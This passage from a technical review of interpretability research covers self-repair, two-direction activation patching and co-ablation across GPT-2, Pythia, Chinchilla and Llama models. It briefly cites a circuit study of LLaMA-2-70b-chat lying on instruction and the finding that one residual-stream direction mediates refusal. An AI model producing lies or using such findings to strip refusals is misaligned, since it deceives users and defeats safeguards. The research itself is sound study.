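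The last row explains much of this. In the small model, the correct name has a larger lead in the middle layers than at the output, because later heads reduce it. Removing the copying heads weakens that reduction. In the 12B model, later heads reduce the lead very little, so weakening their effect recovers little. In a separate comparison with about 0.8 logits removed, other attention heads also offset less of the remaining loss in the larger model, 9% at 12B compared with about 80% at 410M. The overall trend also appeared in the OPT models.

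On this task, ablation shows the role of the copying heads more accurately at 12 billion parameters than at 410 million. This is only one circuit, and the evidence from 70B models is mixed. In Llama-3.1-70B, nothing compensated for the loss of the abstract-rule heads, which fits the trend. But the two Chinchilla components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, which could indicate self-repair.

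### What one-at-a-time patching misses

Self-repair is one example of how a component's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows how this dependence distorts ordinary patching.

In the earlier example with the Colosseum and the Louvre, copying one head's clean output into the corrupted run raised the logit difference from −3.0 to −1.0, a gain of 2.0. Suppose that copying the head's corrupted output into the clean run lowers the difference from +5.0 to +4.5, a loss of 0.5. The same head on the same pair of prompts then has a measured effect of either 2.0 or 0.5, depending on the direction of the patch.

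The gap between the two is the interaction:

$$\text{INT} = Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{restored}} - Y_{\text{removed}} + Y_{\text{corrupted}}$$

Here $Y$ is the logit difference in each of the four runs, so the interaction is 5.0 + 1.0 − 4.5 − 3.0 = −1.5. A negative value means that the head matters less when the rest of the model is working normally, as happens when the head has a backup, and a positive value means that it matters more.

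Both kinds are large in the repeated-names circuit of GPT-2 small:

| Head | Gain when restored (rank of 144) | Loss when removed (rank of 144) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Head 9 in layer 9, which copies the right name | 2.58 (1st) | 0.29 (12th) |
| Head 5 in layer 5, which helps to detect the repeated name | 0.02 (19th) | 1.08 (2nd) |

A study that only removed components would underrate the first head, and a study that only restored them would nearly miss the second.

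The interaction vanishes if the rest of the model responds linearly, and it tends to grow as the two prompts become more different. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two rankings of heads in GPT-2 small were almost identical (a correlation of 0.996). When the corrupted prompt used three unrelated names, the correlation fell to 0.51. The Chinchilla experiments patched between unrelated exam questions, so their results may well include large interactions.

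The tests covered three sizes of GPT-2 and models from the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. Agreement between the rankings was often lower in models larger than GPT-2 small, falling to 0.15 on the names task and 0.10 on the task about years. Size could explain this, but the lowest value on the names task came from GPT-2 medium, not the larger GPT-2 XL.

Groups of components can also interact in unexpected ways. In GPT-2 small, replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while replacing only the 26 heads in the circuit lowered it by 4.75. The other 118 heads help slightly while the circuit is intact, but push the model towards the wrong name when the circuit's outputs are replaced. On the task about years, removing two early MLPs separately lowered performance by 0.37 and 0.52 logits, but removing both lowered it by 1.11, more than the sum.

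Vaidvanathan and colleagues recommend measuring the interaction as a warning sign, but they offer no correction that would make single-component scores reliable. Subtracting the interaction leaves only the gain from restoring a component, and ranking by that gain pushes most of the heads that detect the repeated name out of the top 26. Measuring the interaction takes patches in both directions, roughly twice the usual number of runs. A small value means that the direction of the patch hardly matters for that component.

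Finding backups requires removing components together. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested this on the eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small. Ranking heads by the damage from removing each one alone placed a backup head above a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time, barely better than chance. Ranking them by how much their importance grew after the three main copying heads were removed raised this to 94%.

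That shortcut needs a good guess about which heads to remove first. Without one, GPT-2 small has about 10,300 pairs of heads to test, and a model with 5,120 heads has 13.1 million. Testing groups of three would add many more. The clearest reason large models are harder to localize is that the tests that exposed the hidden parts of the best-known small circuit would take too much compute, whether or not the mechanism is more complicated.

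### Why the shares of heads do not compare

The head counts from the main studies seem to suggest that behaviours are far more concentrated in large models:

| | GPT-2 small | Chinchilla 70B | LLaMA-2-70b-chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Repeated names | Choosing a letter | Lying on instruction |
| Heads | 26 of 144 (18%) | 32 of 5,120 (0.6%) | 46 of 5,120 (0.9%) |
| Part of the process | From detecting the name to the output | Final stage | Five middle layers |
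| Rule for inclusion | Traced by hand, stage by stage | Largest direct effects, up to 80% of the positive total, alongside 13 MLPs | Accuracy fell when the head was left out of a patch |
| Main test | Heads outside the circuit ablated, 87% of the logit difference kept | Patch recovered most of the accuracy on another question | Patch raised accuracy from 4% to 83% |

The closest match in GPT-2 small to Chinchilla's final-stage list would be the three main heads that copy the name to the output, or 2% of all its heads. Compared with that, the share of heads on Chinchilla's list is about three times smaller, though the two cutoffs still differ. Comparing the shares at face value makes the share at 70 billion parameters 20 to 30 times smaller, or about 29 times for the final-stage list.

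The tests also differed. The 26 heads in GPT-2 small were tested with the other 118 ablated. Both 70B studies patched a few heads in a model that was otherwise running normally, so thousands of other heads could still contribute. Neither showed that the heads on its list would be enough if the others were ablated. The lying study's list also leaves out the inhibitory heads, which worked against the patch.

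Comparing percentages of heads across sizes could mislead even if the task and method were matched. A 70B model has about 36 times as many heads as GPT-2 small, so if a task needed 30 heads in both, the share would fall from 21% to 0.6% with no change in the mechanism. The raw counts of 26, 32 and 46 are much closer together, but they also come from different tasks and methods. Results can also differ widely between models of similar size, as they did for function vectors in GPT-J and Mistral 7B.

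A fair test would apply the same task, rule for including components and standard of completeness to models ranging from small ones up to 70 billion parameters. The repeated-names task would suit this, since large models should perform it easily. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

### How much of a commercial model researchers can explain

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) gives a rare success rate for a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose size is undisclosed. The researchers drew an attribution graph for each prompt, which maps how interpretable features influence each other as the model produces its answer. They checked parts of each graph by suppressing or boosting features. They felt that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graphs captured only a small part of the mechanism.

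The one-quarter figure is the researchers' own judgement, and there seems to be no matching figure for a small model, so we can't tell from it whether size caused the failures. Some of the failures came from the tool. For example, the graphs take each head's attention pattern as given, so they don't show why a head attended to one word and not another.

Other behaviours are much simpler to control. Researchers have found that a single direction in the residual stream mediates refusal in chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. How far a behaviour can be localized may therefore depend at least as much on the behaviour as on model size.
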